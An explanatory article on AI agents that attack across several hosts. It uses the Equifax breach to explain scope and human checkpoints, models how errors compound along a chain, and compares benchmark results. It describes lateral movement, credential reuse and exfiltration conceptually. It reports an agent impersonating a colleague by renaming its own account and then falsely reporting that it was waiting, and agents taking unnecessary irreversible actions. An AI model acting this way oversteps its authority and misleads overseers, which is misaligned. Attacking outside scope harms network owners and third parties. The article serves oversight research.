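# AI agents that attack across several hosts: chained exploits, lateral movement, and human checkpoints between stages

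## What an attack across several hosts is, and what scope and checkpoints are for

A multi-host attack is an intrusion that spreads from one computer on a network to others. The attacker gets into one machine, searches it, and uses what they find, such as a password or a connection to an internal network, to get into the next. Human intruders have long worked this way. AI agents, which are language models joined to software that runs commands for them, can now do it too, at least on test networks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that captured at least one key machine or data store in 37 of 40 such networks.

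Each step in an attack across several hosts depends on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can lead an agent far from where its operators wanted it to be. Two safeguards are meant to prevent this: a scope that limits what the agent may touch, and human checkpoints where the agent stops while a person decides whether the next stage may begin.

### The Equifax breach of 2017

Equifax is an American company that holds credit records on more than 200 million people. In 2017 attackers took personal data on at least 145.5 million of them. Singer and colleagues use the breach as their opening example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, is among the official investigators that have documented it in detail. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) relies largely on what Equifax and its security consultant told the auditors.

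The attack on Equifax began at its website for disputing errors in credit reports. The site ran on web servers. Security writers call any such machine, from a server to an office laptop, a host. The software on these hosts had a flaw that the US government's computer emergency team had warned about in March 2017. Two days later, somebody was scanning Equifax's systems for it. A repaired version of the software was available for free, but Equifax sent its internal notice to an outdated list of recipients, and it never reached the people responsible for the dispute website. The company's own scan also missed the flaw.

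An exploit is code or input that turns such a flaw into access. Here it let strangers run commands on the server. The first host where an attacker can do this is called a foothold. The intruders who took the data entered on 13 May. According to the House Oversight Committee (2018), they installed web-based backdoors for remote control, and the attack lasted 76 days.

According to Singer and colleagues, the attackers infected two web servers, found credentials on one of them, used these to compromise the database servers and took data from 48 databases. A credential is whatever a computer accepts as proof of identity, usually a username and password. These were stored in plain text, so anyone who opened the file could read them.

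The official accounts give a different location for the file. GAO reports that the attackers sent queries from the portal to other databases and found a data repository that held the usernames and passwords. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, describes a storage space connected to the portal's databases. The location affects what a safeguard could have caught. If the passwords were on the web server, the attackers found them by searching a machine they already controlled, but if they were in a repository behind it, the attackers had moved beyond the web server before they had any passwords.

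Going from the portal to the databases was lateral movement. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers the ways intruders enter and control remote systems on a network, whether they install their own tools or log in with legitimate credentials. Equifax's attackers logged in with the passwords, so they needed no further software flaw. The portal server was their pivot, a compromised host that gives an attacker a route to hosts they could not reach before. They sent their queries through encrypted channels that already connected the portal to other systems, where the traffic blended in with normal activity. Equifax had a device for inspecting that traffic, but a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, and the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected.

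MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* defines privilege escalation as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network. The usual example involves a single host, where an attacker starts with the limited rights of the account that runs a website and finds a way to become the machine's administrator. GAO's account of the Equifax breach describes no such step. Instead, the attackers gained greater rights across the network because the file contained credentials that the FTC describes as administrative.

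### Chains on one host and chains across hosts

An exploit chain is a series of weaknesses in which each makes the next usable. The chain can be confined to one machine, as when a flaw in a web application lets an attacker run commands and a second flaw in the operating system then gives full control. Singer and colleagues count that as a single-host attack, however many steps it takes. Most of the earlier tests of AI attackers they survey stayed within one host. Besides their own, they list only one automated system built on language models that anyone had tested on several hosts. Some links in a chain may not be software flaws. At Equifax, attackers got in through an unpatched server, found a carelessly stored file, and used it to reach other systems.

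A single-host attack ends on the machine where it began, and the tester knows in advance whose machine that is. Once an attack moves beyond the first host, the tester no longer knows in advance whose machines it will involve, and what the attacker can reach changes with every hop. Singer and colleagues built a network modelled on Equifax's and had their system attack it, using Anthropic's language model Sonnet 4 to plan the attack. The system scanned the outward-facing network, found web servers with a known flaw and broke into one of them, but no route led further into the network from there. It then broke into the other web server, where it found the passwords for the databases. Both servers had a flaw of the same severity, so a list of flaws would not have shown which server led to the databases. The system also had to move the stolen data through another host to get it out, so it copied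 the data from a database to a web server and downloaded it from there.

Credentials can widen an attacker's reach faster than flaws do. Equifax's dispute portal used 3 databases, but the passwords in one file gave the attackers access to 48 more that had nothing to do with the portal. Equifax had not segmented its network, which means dividing it so that unrelated systems cannot communicate. Stolen passwords also remain valid after the portal is taken offline, until somebody changes them.

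Each hop may also give the attacker access to someone else's data or machines. Equifax owned all the databases in this case, but the records in them were about members of the public, many of whom had presumably never filed a dispute. On another network, the next host may belong to a supplier, a customer or a cloud provider. The owner of the first host cannot give permission on their behalf.

### The agent and its harness

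An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results. The model produces only text. Ordinary software, called the harness, runs the commands in that text and returns the output to the model. The harness also keeps the records and can refuse an action. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both coding tools, are harnesses. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) uses such tools to test how well current models attack networks.

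Singer and colleagues describe the work of expert human attack teams as a loop. The team decides on a task, carries it out, and updates its picture of what it knows and which machines it controls, then repeats these steps until it has reached its goals or run out of time. An agent follows the same loop in text. In the Equifax replay, the model's first plan was a scan. The harness ran it and returned a set of web servers with a flaw, and the model's next plan was to break into one of them. The update needs the most care because every later plan can build on a wrong entry in the record, such as a host that the agent mistakenly takes to be part of the test.

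In the simplest harnesses, that record is just the growing transcript of commands and outputs. Singer and colleagues found one run whose transcript reached 108 commands and 54,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file paths. They suspect that such clutter makes it hard for a model to keep to a plan. Their system therefore stores hosts and findings in a structured database and has the model specify whole tasks, such as a scan or a lateral move to a given host, which conventional programs carry out.

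They built it this way for reliability, but the design also affects control. A harness that receives a request to move to a named host can check the name against a list before anything happens, whereas one that passes on raw commands first has to determine which host each command would reach.

### What each safeguard could have stopped

Suppose Equifax had hired a tester in spring 2017 to attack its dispute portal with an AI agent, and the agent had taken the same path as the real attackers.

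The scope is the set of hosts, accounts, actions and times that the owner's authorisation covers; testers usually set it down in written rules of engagement. If the scope had listed the portal's web servers and its 3 databases, the scan and the break-in would have been legitimate. In Singer and colleagues' account, reading the password file would also have been legitimate, and the first forbidden act would have been the first login to an unrelated database. In GAO's account, the agent might have gone out of scope earlier, when it searched through other databases. In either case, the scope would keep the agent out of the 48 databases, provided that something checks each action against the list.

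Restricting the scope also limits what a test can find. The most valuable finding for Equifax would have been that one file gave access to dozens of unrelated databases, and a tester confined to the portal might never have proved it. Singer and colleagues argue for testing entire networks because such a test could have shown how an unpatched flaw and a plain-text password combine. But a scope covering the entire network would not have stopped any step in the Equifax sequence, so a test with a wider scope depends more on its checkpoints.

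A stage is a part of the attack with its own result, such as first access or movement into a new part of the network. A checkpoint is a halt between stages at which a person must decide whether the agent goes on. In the Equifax sequence, the obvious place for a checkpoint is between finding the passwords and first using them, when nobody has yet touched the 48 databases. The person in charge could permit a single login as proof and forbid reading any records. They could also telephone the owner of the databases, or end the test there because it has already produced its main finding. A checkpoint can therefore let the person in charge respond to something that the writer of the scope did not foresee.

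It can also fail in ways that a list of hosts cannot. If the agent treats finding the passwords and using them as one stage, the halt comes too late. If its summary mentions only "configuration files", the person approves without knowing what they have approved. Watching the agent at work is a poor substitute for a real halt, because the agent may be too quick. In the replay the model went straight from finding the passwords to a plan for infecting all the databases, and successful attacks across the test networks took between 12 and 54 minutes from start to finish. (No defenders were at work on those networks, and the real attackers had reasons to go slowly.)

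Per-action approval, which looks like the strictest of these controls, requires a person to approve each command before it runs. At Equifax, it could have stopped the first login to an unrelated database if the approver had recognised the database's name. But the attackers ran about 9,000 queries, which would have taken about 150 hours to approve at one minute each. Hardly any single query would have stood out, because the harm came from their number and combined results. GAO lists the lack of a limit on query frequency among the factors that helped the attackers. A cap on queries, written into the scope, would probably have done more here than approving each one.

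Having a person enter every command does not amount to human approval. PentestGPT, an earlier AI system for security testing, recommends commands and leaves a person to enter them. When Singer and colleagues tested it, they typed in whatever it recommended at each step.

### Three settings

Evidence about agents that attack networks comes from penetration tests, capability evaluations, and real crimes or state operations. Writers often mix these sources, although checkpoints serve a different purpose in each.

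A penetration test is an attack that the system's owner has authorised to find weaknesses. Liu and colleagues explain that it goes further than a search for flaws by testing whether weaknesses lead to real harm and whether several steps combine into a larger compromise. Such tests often run on live systems that hold real records. Scope and checkpoints protect the owner, whose services may fail or whose data may leak, and third parties whose machines or records the agent can reach.

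A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. It usually runs in a cyber range, a network built for attack exercises and cut off from real systems. Liu and colleagues built 8 ranges with 156 internal hosts in total, and their software deploys each range in isolation and resets it between runs. Nobody loses anything if the agent wrecks a host there. Evaluators have good reason to leave out checkpoints inside the range, because human intervention would spoil a measurement of how far the agent gets on its own. Safety then depends on the isolation. If the agent gets out, it can affect people who never agreed to take part. The scope that matters is therefore the edge of the range, and a checkpoint is most useful just before any action that would cross it.

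The actual Equifax breach belongs to the third setting. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* alleges that the four routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files daily. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them. Nobody had authorised the operation, so it had no scope in the sense used here. Attackers may still pause between stages for a superior's review, for instance to avoid detection or to drop a target that is not worth the effort, but such a pause serves the attacker and does not make the victim safer. When investigators report that a human approved the stages of a criminal operation, they are describing how the criminals managed their work. Equifax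 could rely only on its own defences, which had failed because of an unapplied patch, a password file, an undivided network and an expired certificate.

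## The arithmetic of errors that build up over a chain

In the simplest model of a chain like the one in the Equifax replay, each of n steps succeeds independently with the same probability p, so the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n. A 32-step chain succeeds about 19% of the time if p is 95% (0.95^32 = 0.194) and 72.5% of the time if p is 99%. Raising p by those four percentage points, a difference that would hardly show in a test of single steps, makes the whole chain almost four times as likely to succeed.

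Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a chain can be before its chance of success drops to a given level s. The length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of success at each step. For an even chance of completing the chain, the limit is about 14 steps at 95% per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once a model is fairly reliable, cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it complete chains about ten times as long. They offer the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

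### Half-lives and hazard rates

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied much the same idea to data from METR, a research organisation that runs AI agents on tasks and measures how long people need for them. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute a person would need for the task, no matter how much it has already completed. This is p^n with human minutes in place of steps. On this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute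 tasks. The ratio between those lengths is about a quarter, where the model predicts a third, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

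Less than a year later, Hamilton (2026) challenged the claim about agents by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, the shape, that lets the hazard rise or fall during a task. The hazard is constant if the shape is 1 and falls if it is lower. The shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton warned that the data were limited and that METR's own curve fitted about as well. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). If it is right, a half-life estimate is too pessimistic about tasks longer than the half-life and too optimistic about shorter ones.

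The falling hazard may be an artefact of mixing easy and hard networks, though, as Ord had already explained in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all networks are easy for an agent, with 99% success at each step, and half are hard, with 90%. Across all runs, the average success per step rises from 95.2% over the first eight steps to 97.6% over the next 24, even though the agent does not improve during any run. The average rises because most attempts on the hard networks have failed by then, and the remaining runs are mainly on easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of the kinds METR and Hamilton fit can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

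Zhao then uses repeated attempts at the same task. If these nearly always all succeed or all fail, the tasks differ widely in difficulty, and that mix alone can make the hazard appear to fall. In METR's older data release, this analysis points to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, the evidence disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that somebody actually timed. The result also depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao reports having checked. Nobody can yet tell from success rates whether the thirtieth step of a chain is riskier than the third, so the p^n model is a reasonable baseline but not an established description of how risk changes along a chain.

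### Failures that end the chain and errors that nobody notices

These success rates measure only whether the agent finished its task. An agent that broke into a stranger's server along the way would get the same score. "Compounding error" can therefore mean either a growing chance that the agent fails its task or a growing chance that it attacks a system it shouldn't.

An error can end the attack, as when an exploit does not work, a login fails or the agent runs out of time. The p^n model describes this case. An error can also go unnoticed, for example when the agent records a supplier's server as the client's or uses an account outside its scope. Everything still works, and later steps build on the error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists a wrong ID among the small mistakes that spread this way, and points out that the results can be consistent with each other and still wrong.

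*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The software permitted this, although the task gave the agent no authority to change user accounts. The agent then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

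Engineers of large computers have long faced the same distinction. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) contrast failures that show at once with silent errors that corrupt data before anybody detects them. A checkpoint in their field is a saved copy of the computer's state and involves no human decision. The machine can restart from its last checkpoint after a crash, but a checkpoint saved after a silent error may contain the corruption too, so one of their remedies is to add a verification step and calculate how often to run it.

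More capable models have fewer chain-ending failures, so they take more steps at which an unnoticed error can occur. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of a chain-ending failure and a 1% chance of an unnoticed error. With a limit of 32 actions, the agent makes at least one unnoticed error in (0.01/0.06) × (1 − 0.94^32) = 14.4% of runs. If a better model cuts chain-ending failures to 1% and the other rate stays the same, the figure rises to (0.01/0.02) × (1 − 0.98^32) = 23.8%. The better model would have to bring its unnoticed errors below about 0.57% per action to do no worse than the old one. It might, since the two rates may well fall together, but chain-ending failures will probably fall faster because a failed exploit usually returns an error message that an agent can learn from, while a login to the wrong company's server does not.

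### An example with three checkpoints

Long agent tasks often run to about 30 steps, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), so this example uses an attack with 32 actions in four stages of eight. To isolate the effect of unnoticed errors, it assumes that nothing ends the chain and that each action has a 1% chance of an unnoticed error. It also assumes that a person checks the work after each of the first three stages and has an 80% chance of catching and repairing an error from the stage just finished.

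| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One stage contains an error | 1 − 0.99^8 | 7.73% |
| Some error passes into a later stage, no checkpoints | 1 − 0.99^24 | 21.4% |
| One stage passes on an error despite its checkpoint | 0.0773 × 0.2 | 1.55% |
| Some error passes into a later stage, three checkpoints | 1 − (1 − 0.0155)^3 | 4.6% |
| At least one wrong action occurs, with or without checkpoints | 1 − 0.99^32 | 27.5% |

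(The second line uses 24 actions because an error in the last stage has no later stage to pass into.)

The checkpoints cut the spread of errors by nearly four fifths, but the chance of a wrong action stays at 27.5% because each review comes after the act. This would be true even if the reviewer ended the whole attack on finding the first error. Repairs can raise the figure slightly if they involve extra actions. Lowering it requires intervention before the act. If a person reviewed every action in advance and stopped 80% of the wrong ones, the figure would be 6.2% (1 − 0.998^32), but this would take 32 decisions instead of the three that the checkpoints need. A harness that blocks actions outside the scope also works in advance, and it doesn't need a person to decide each time.

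The 4.6% assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors. It falls to 2.3% if they catch 90%, and rises to 11.1% if they catch half and 15.4% if they catch 30%. A catch rate of 30% is plausible. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six leading AI models could find the first mistake in records of agent runs. The best results were 27% of mistakes located in software engineering and 32% in computer use. Locating the exact step is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these figures are not equivalent to the catch rates above, but they suggest that 80% is optimistic for an AI reviewer.

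Comparing checkpoint spacings requires another measure, because changing the number of stages also changes what counts as a later stage. Suppose a single error occurs at a random point among the 32 actions. With stages of length L and a catch rate c, the average number of further actions before a repair or the end of the run is (L − 1)/2 + (1 − c)(32 − L)/2. The first term is the average number of actions left in the stage where the error occurs. The second is the average number of actions after that stage, weighted by the chance that the reviewer misses the error.

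| Actions per stage | Checkpoints | Average further actions, 80% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 15.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 31 | 3.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few checkpoints. The last row holds only if the reviewer is as careful on the thirty-first review as on the first. If the catch rate dropped below about 62% under that load, 31 reviews would do worse than three reviews with a catch rate of 80%.

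### Retries and repair

The p^n model allows no second attempts. This is too strict for failures that would otherwise end the chain, because an agent whose exploit fails can try again. One independent retry at each step raises a 95% per-step success rate to 99.75%, and the chance of completing 32 steps from 19% to 92%. The real gain is smaller, because an exploit that failed for a lasting reason will fail again.

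An unnoticed error gives the agent no reason to retry. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake, if any. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged it. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake about one time in seven. In software engineering, agents failed to catch 76% of mistakes by reasoning alone, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed the problem. In computer use, they usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. An attacking agent can see whether a login worked, but not whether the owner had authorised it.

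In the example, a checkpoint also has to correct the errors it catches. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in 7. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false state. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. No human has checked these annotations yet, and a sample of failed runs cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are overall.

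If a reviewer notices 80% of errors but repairs only half of those, the effective catch rate in the example is 40% and the 4.6% becomes 13.3%. When an agent has mistaken a supplier's server for the client's, repairing the error means deleting the entry, any passwords taken from that server, and every plan that depends on those passwords.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task didn't require the models to plan or to recall anything from training. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model's chance of an unbroken run of correct answers fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

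To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to control the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level because the text had grown longer, though this drop nearly vanished in the largest models. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning, and larger models did not avoid it. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

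That remedy may not carry over to attacks. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, while an agent on a network has to consult its record to know which hosts it controls. The experiment also scored a correct addition to a wrong total as correct, so it measured whether errors lead to new ones. It did not measure how far an agent gets by reasoning correctly from a false belief, which matters more for scope.

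Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in realistic tasks. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this gap may come from hard tasks in which agents go wrong throughout, the same mixing problem as in METR's data. Still, clustering makes p^n less accurate. At the software engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 21% of 32-step runs would be error-free, but with clustering 38% are. The formula therefore overestimates how many runs contain an error, and the runs that do contain one have more errors than it implies. In the checkpoint example, the share of runs with an error would stay at 27.5%, but if each error raised the chance of another at the next action to 40%, the average number of errors per run would rise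 from 0.32 to 0.51.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long agent tasks, cites evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage and that coding agents show warning signs before they fail. If attack agents behave similarly, evenly spaced checkpoints are unlikely to be best.

### Reviewers who miss the same things

In the example, each checkpoint covers only the stage just finished. If the reviewer also rechecks earlier stages, there are three chances to catch an error from the first stage. If each review independently has an 80% chance of catching an error, the probability that at least one error remains when the last stage begins is 1 − (1 − 0.0773 × 0.008)(1 − 0.0773 × 0.04)(1 − 0.0773 × 0.2), or 1.9%. If the reviewer misses the same errors every time, perhaps because the agent leaves out of its summaries who owns each host, the probability is 4.6%, the same as without the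 extra reviews.

Repeated misses seem likely, because each of the six AI judges that Rahman and colleagues tested tended to err in one direction, either raising too many false alarms or missing real failures. A second reading by the same judge would not correct that bias. Human participants in the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also missed small but consequential errors. Wang and colleagues favour an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored. Their annotator estimated that such a judge would have reached 70 of the 95 failures, but they have not rerun the agents with one in place.

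### Acts that nobody can reverse

In the example, a repair completely undoes the error. That is unrealistic if the agent has deleted data or crashed a third party's server. Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for unsafe actions with the help of AI judges and found 65, some in runs that the benchmark had scored as solved. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. In one run, the agent deleted the packages installed in its own environment.

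Suppose 4 of the 32 actions are irreversible. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is 3.9% (1 − 0.99^4), and reviewing them afterwards doesn't lower it. If a person reviews each of the four in advance and stops 80% of the wrong ones, the chance drops to 0.8% (1 − 0.998^4). *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where an action affects anyone other than the person who delegated the task. But someone must first recognise these actions, and simple filters may not be enough. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, a search for text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

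## How far agents get on test networks

In 2025, most AI agents captured nothing of value on test networks with many hosts. By mid-2026, the best ones sometimes took over a small simulated company from end to end. The tests differ in size, budget and what counts as success, so their results don't form a single trend, and no score directly predicts how an agent would perform on a real network.

### MHBench and Incalmo

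Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 test networks, and Incalmo, the attack system that replayed the Equifax breach. Each network has 22 to 50 hosts and 2 to 48 critical assets. In 10 of the networks, these assets are data files that the attacker has to steal, and in the other 30 they are key hosts that it has to take full control of. Each system got five attempts of up to 75 minutes per network, and a network counted as a success if the system captured at least one asset in at least one attempt.

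The best of the simpler systems tested gave a language model direct command-line access and a prompt that a security expert helped write. Running on Sonnet 4, it succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks.

To find out what went wrong, they wrote reference solutions for 10 of the networks and compared them with the logs. Depending on the language model and the network, 47% to 90% of this system's tasks did nothing to advance the attack, such as trying to guess passwords or attacking services that had no usable flaw. In 6% to 41% of tasks, it got the commands wrong. When an exploit fails, the attacker doesn't get into that host and can't see what lies behind it.

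The system also had unreliable control of the hosts it captured. It often ran the exploit again for each new command instead of installing a program on the host to carry out its commands. This method becomes less reliable with every hop. If each exploit worked 90% of the time, a command that had to pass through three of them would fail about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9^3). The cluttered transcript also made it harder to work across hosts, because a clue from one host may only become useful many commands later, on a different host, when it is easy to miss.

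Incalmo avoids much of this because the language model only chooses among five kinds of task (scanning, lateral movement, privilege escalation, searching a host, and taking data out), and conventional programs do the rest. With Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five attempts. It captured every asset on only 9 networks, even counting all five attempts together. On some of the others, it missed assets because the model took one and stopped.

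Singer and colleagues then tested which parts of the design mattered. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrow ones, such as reading a file, Incalmo failed on all 10 networks with each of ten language models. With the broad tasks, the same ten models, some of them small and cheap, succeeded on 6 to 9 of the 10 networks. When language models also executed every task, the system failed on all three networks in that experiment. The researchers concluded that this way of dividing the work matters more than the size of the model.

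That may have been true only of the models available then. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, on eight MHBench networks with ordinary attack tools and no separate planning layer. Nobody guided the agent, apart from an occasional "continue" when it paused in a long session. In one hour per network, it captured 67 of 164 flags, which are markers planted on the target machines. It found every flag on the four smaller networks, 28 of 55 on two larger ones, and none of the 70 on the last two.

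Singer and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the same harness with Sonnet 4, and it captured nothing. The comparison is loose, though, because one of the networks in the later test had only 6 hosts. MHBench is also public, and its creators had warned that later models might see it in training.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a range called "The Last Ones" that simulates a company network with four subnets and about 20 hosts. The planned attack route has 32 steps, and the agent starts with access to the network. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the route begins with reconnaissance and a break-in through a web application, then continues with stolen credentials and lateral movement. Later the agent has to reverse-engineer unfamiliar software, compromise the system that builds the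 company's own programs, and finally extract the data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026.

| Model | Published | Complete runs | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
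| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The May results are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The earlier count for GPT-5.5 is from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and its average is from The Decoder. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 and has since published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the joint British and American test of that model. TechInformed, which reported the figures, also mentions earlier tests in which the two best closed models, which it does not name, completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

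With only ten attempts per version, three completions are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore be much better on this cyber range than the older one, or no better.

The late steps seem harder than the early ones, judging by the averages. If every step were equally likely to fail, Mythos Preview, which finished 3 of its 10 runs, would have averaged about 18 steps, and Kimi K3, which finished 1 of 10, about 12. They averaged 22 and 17. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which would imply that about a fifth of its runs reached the end, but none did. TechInformed also says that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. So p^n with a constant p probably describes this range poorly, although ten runs per model are too few to prove it.

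The results also depend on how much computing an agent may use. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving at that limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. Stalled runs are hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, another model with published weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. According to AISI, such a stall may mean that a model lacks the skill for the next step or cannot maintain a long plan.

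In the comparison with Kimi K3, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so their scores may overstate what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed it at first. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure was little evidence of whether industrial equipment is hard to attack. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

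None of the posts listed on AISI's blog by 26 October 2026 announces results on either range for the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. AISI's September post on Astra is about unauthorised attacks in simulations. Other evidence suggests that Astra is stronger than its predecessors. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests the security company ran with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on the FrontierCyber test, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra would probably do at least as well on The Last Ones as the models in the table, but this is uncertain because FrontierCyber is a different test.

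### AgentCyberRange

In the 8 ranges that Liu and colleagues built, the agent has to search harder for an attack route because only 43 of the 156 hosts are part of one, and the rest are decoys. Each range has 15 to 23 hosts across 3 to 7 networks. Some ranges have anti-virus software or honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders. In a few, a simulated defender reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. The agent receives the address of its entry point and may take up to 500 steps or two hours.

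GPT-5.5 did best, capturing an average of 31.7% of the targets over three attempts (about 13 of 41, judging from the published percentages). Its score rose to 46.3% when the prompt also named the flaws or gave hints such as where to find leaked credentials. A network map alone helped several agents little, presumably because it does not show which hosts are worth attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, but that figure excludes 12 attempts in which it refused to continue on safety grounds.

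The same agent's results could vary widely between attempts. GPT-5.5 scores 43.9% if a target counts as captured when any of the three attempts reached it. In one attempt it used a ready-made exploit against a message server and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and captured the host. An owner who sees an agent behave well in one rehearsal therefore learns rather little about what it will do in the next run.

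The agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, but they adapted when a defence stopped them. When anti-virus software deleted a backdoor, for example, an agent could alter it and quickly regain access. The agents spent many steps on hosts with no usable weakness. On a test network this only wastes time, but in a penetration test it could take the agent outside the agreed scope.

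No agent completed one attack route, which went through a company wiki. The agents broke into the wiki's server. They then had to recover credentials from it, log in to the wiki and find the password for the company's code repository. The source code there would have let them discover a new flaw in another application, which led to the last host. None of them searched the wiki systematically, so they never found the rest of the route. A later version of PentestGPT failed in the same way.

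Similarly, the three MHBench networks where Incalmo failed all had a vulnerable host that showed up only in a scan from inside, and the model did not seem to account for the fact that scans from different places can give different results. On the 30-host network, Opus 4.6 took over the web servers and the employees' machines but never found the service that led to the databases. In each case the agent broke in but then failed to look around properly, and an agent that does this may also miss signs of who owns the machines around it.

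### Why the results differ so much

| | MHBench with Incalmo | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 22–50 per network | about 20 | 15–23 per range |
| Starting point | outside the network | access already gained | address of an entry point |
| Limit per attempt | 75 minutes | 100 million tokens | 500 steps or 2 hours |
| Defences | none | none | some, in some ranges |
| What the score counts | networks with one asset captured in any of five attempts | attempts that finish all 32 steps | share of targets captured |
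| Best result | 37 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 31.7%, or 46.3% with hints |

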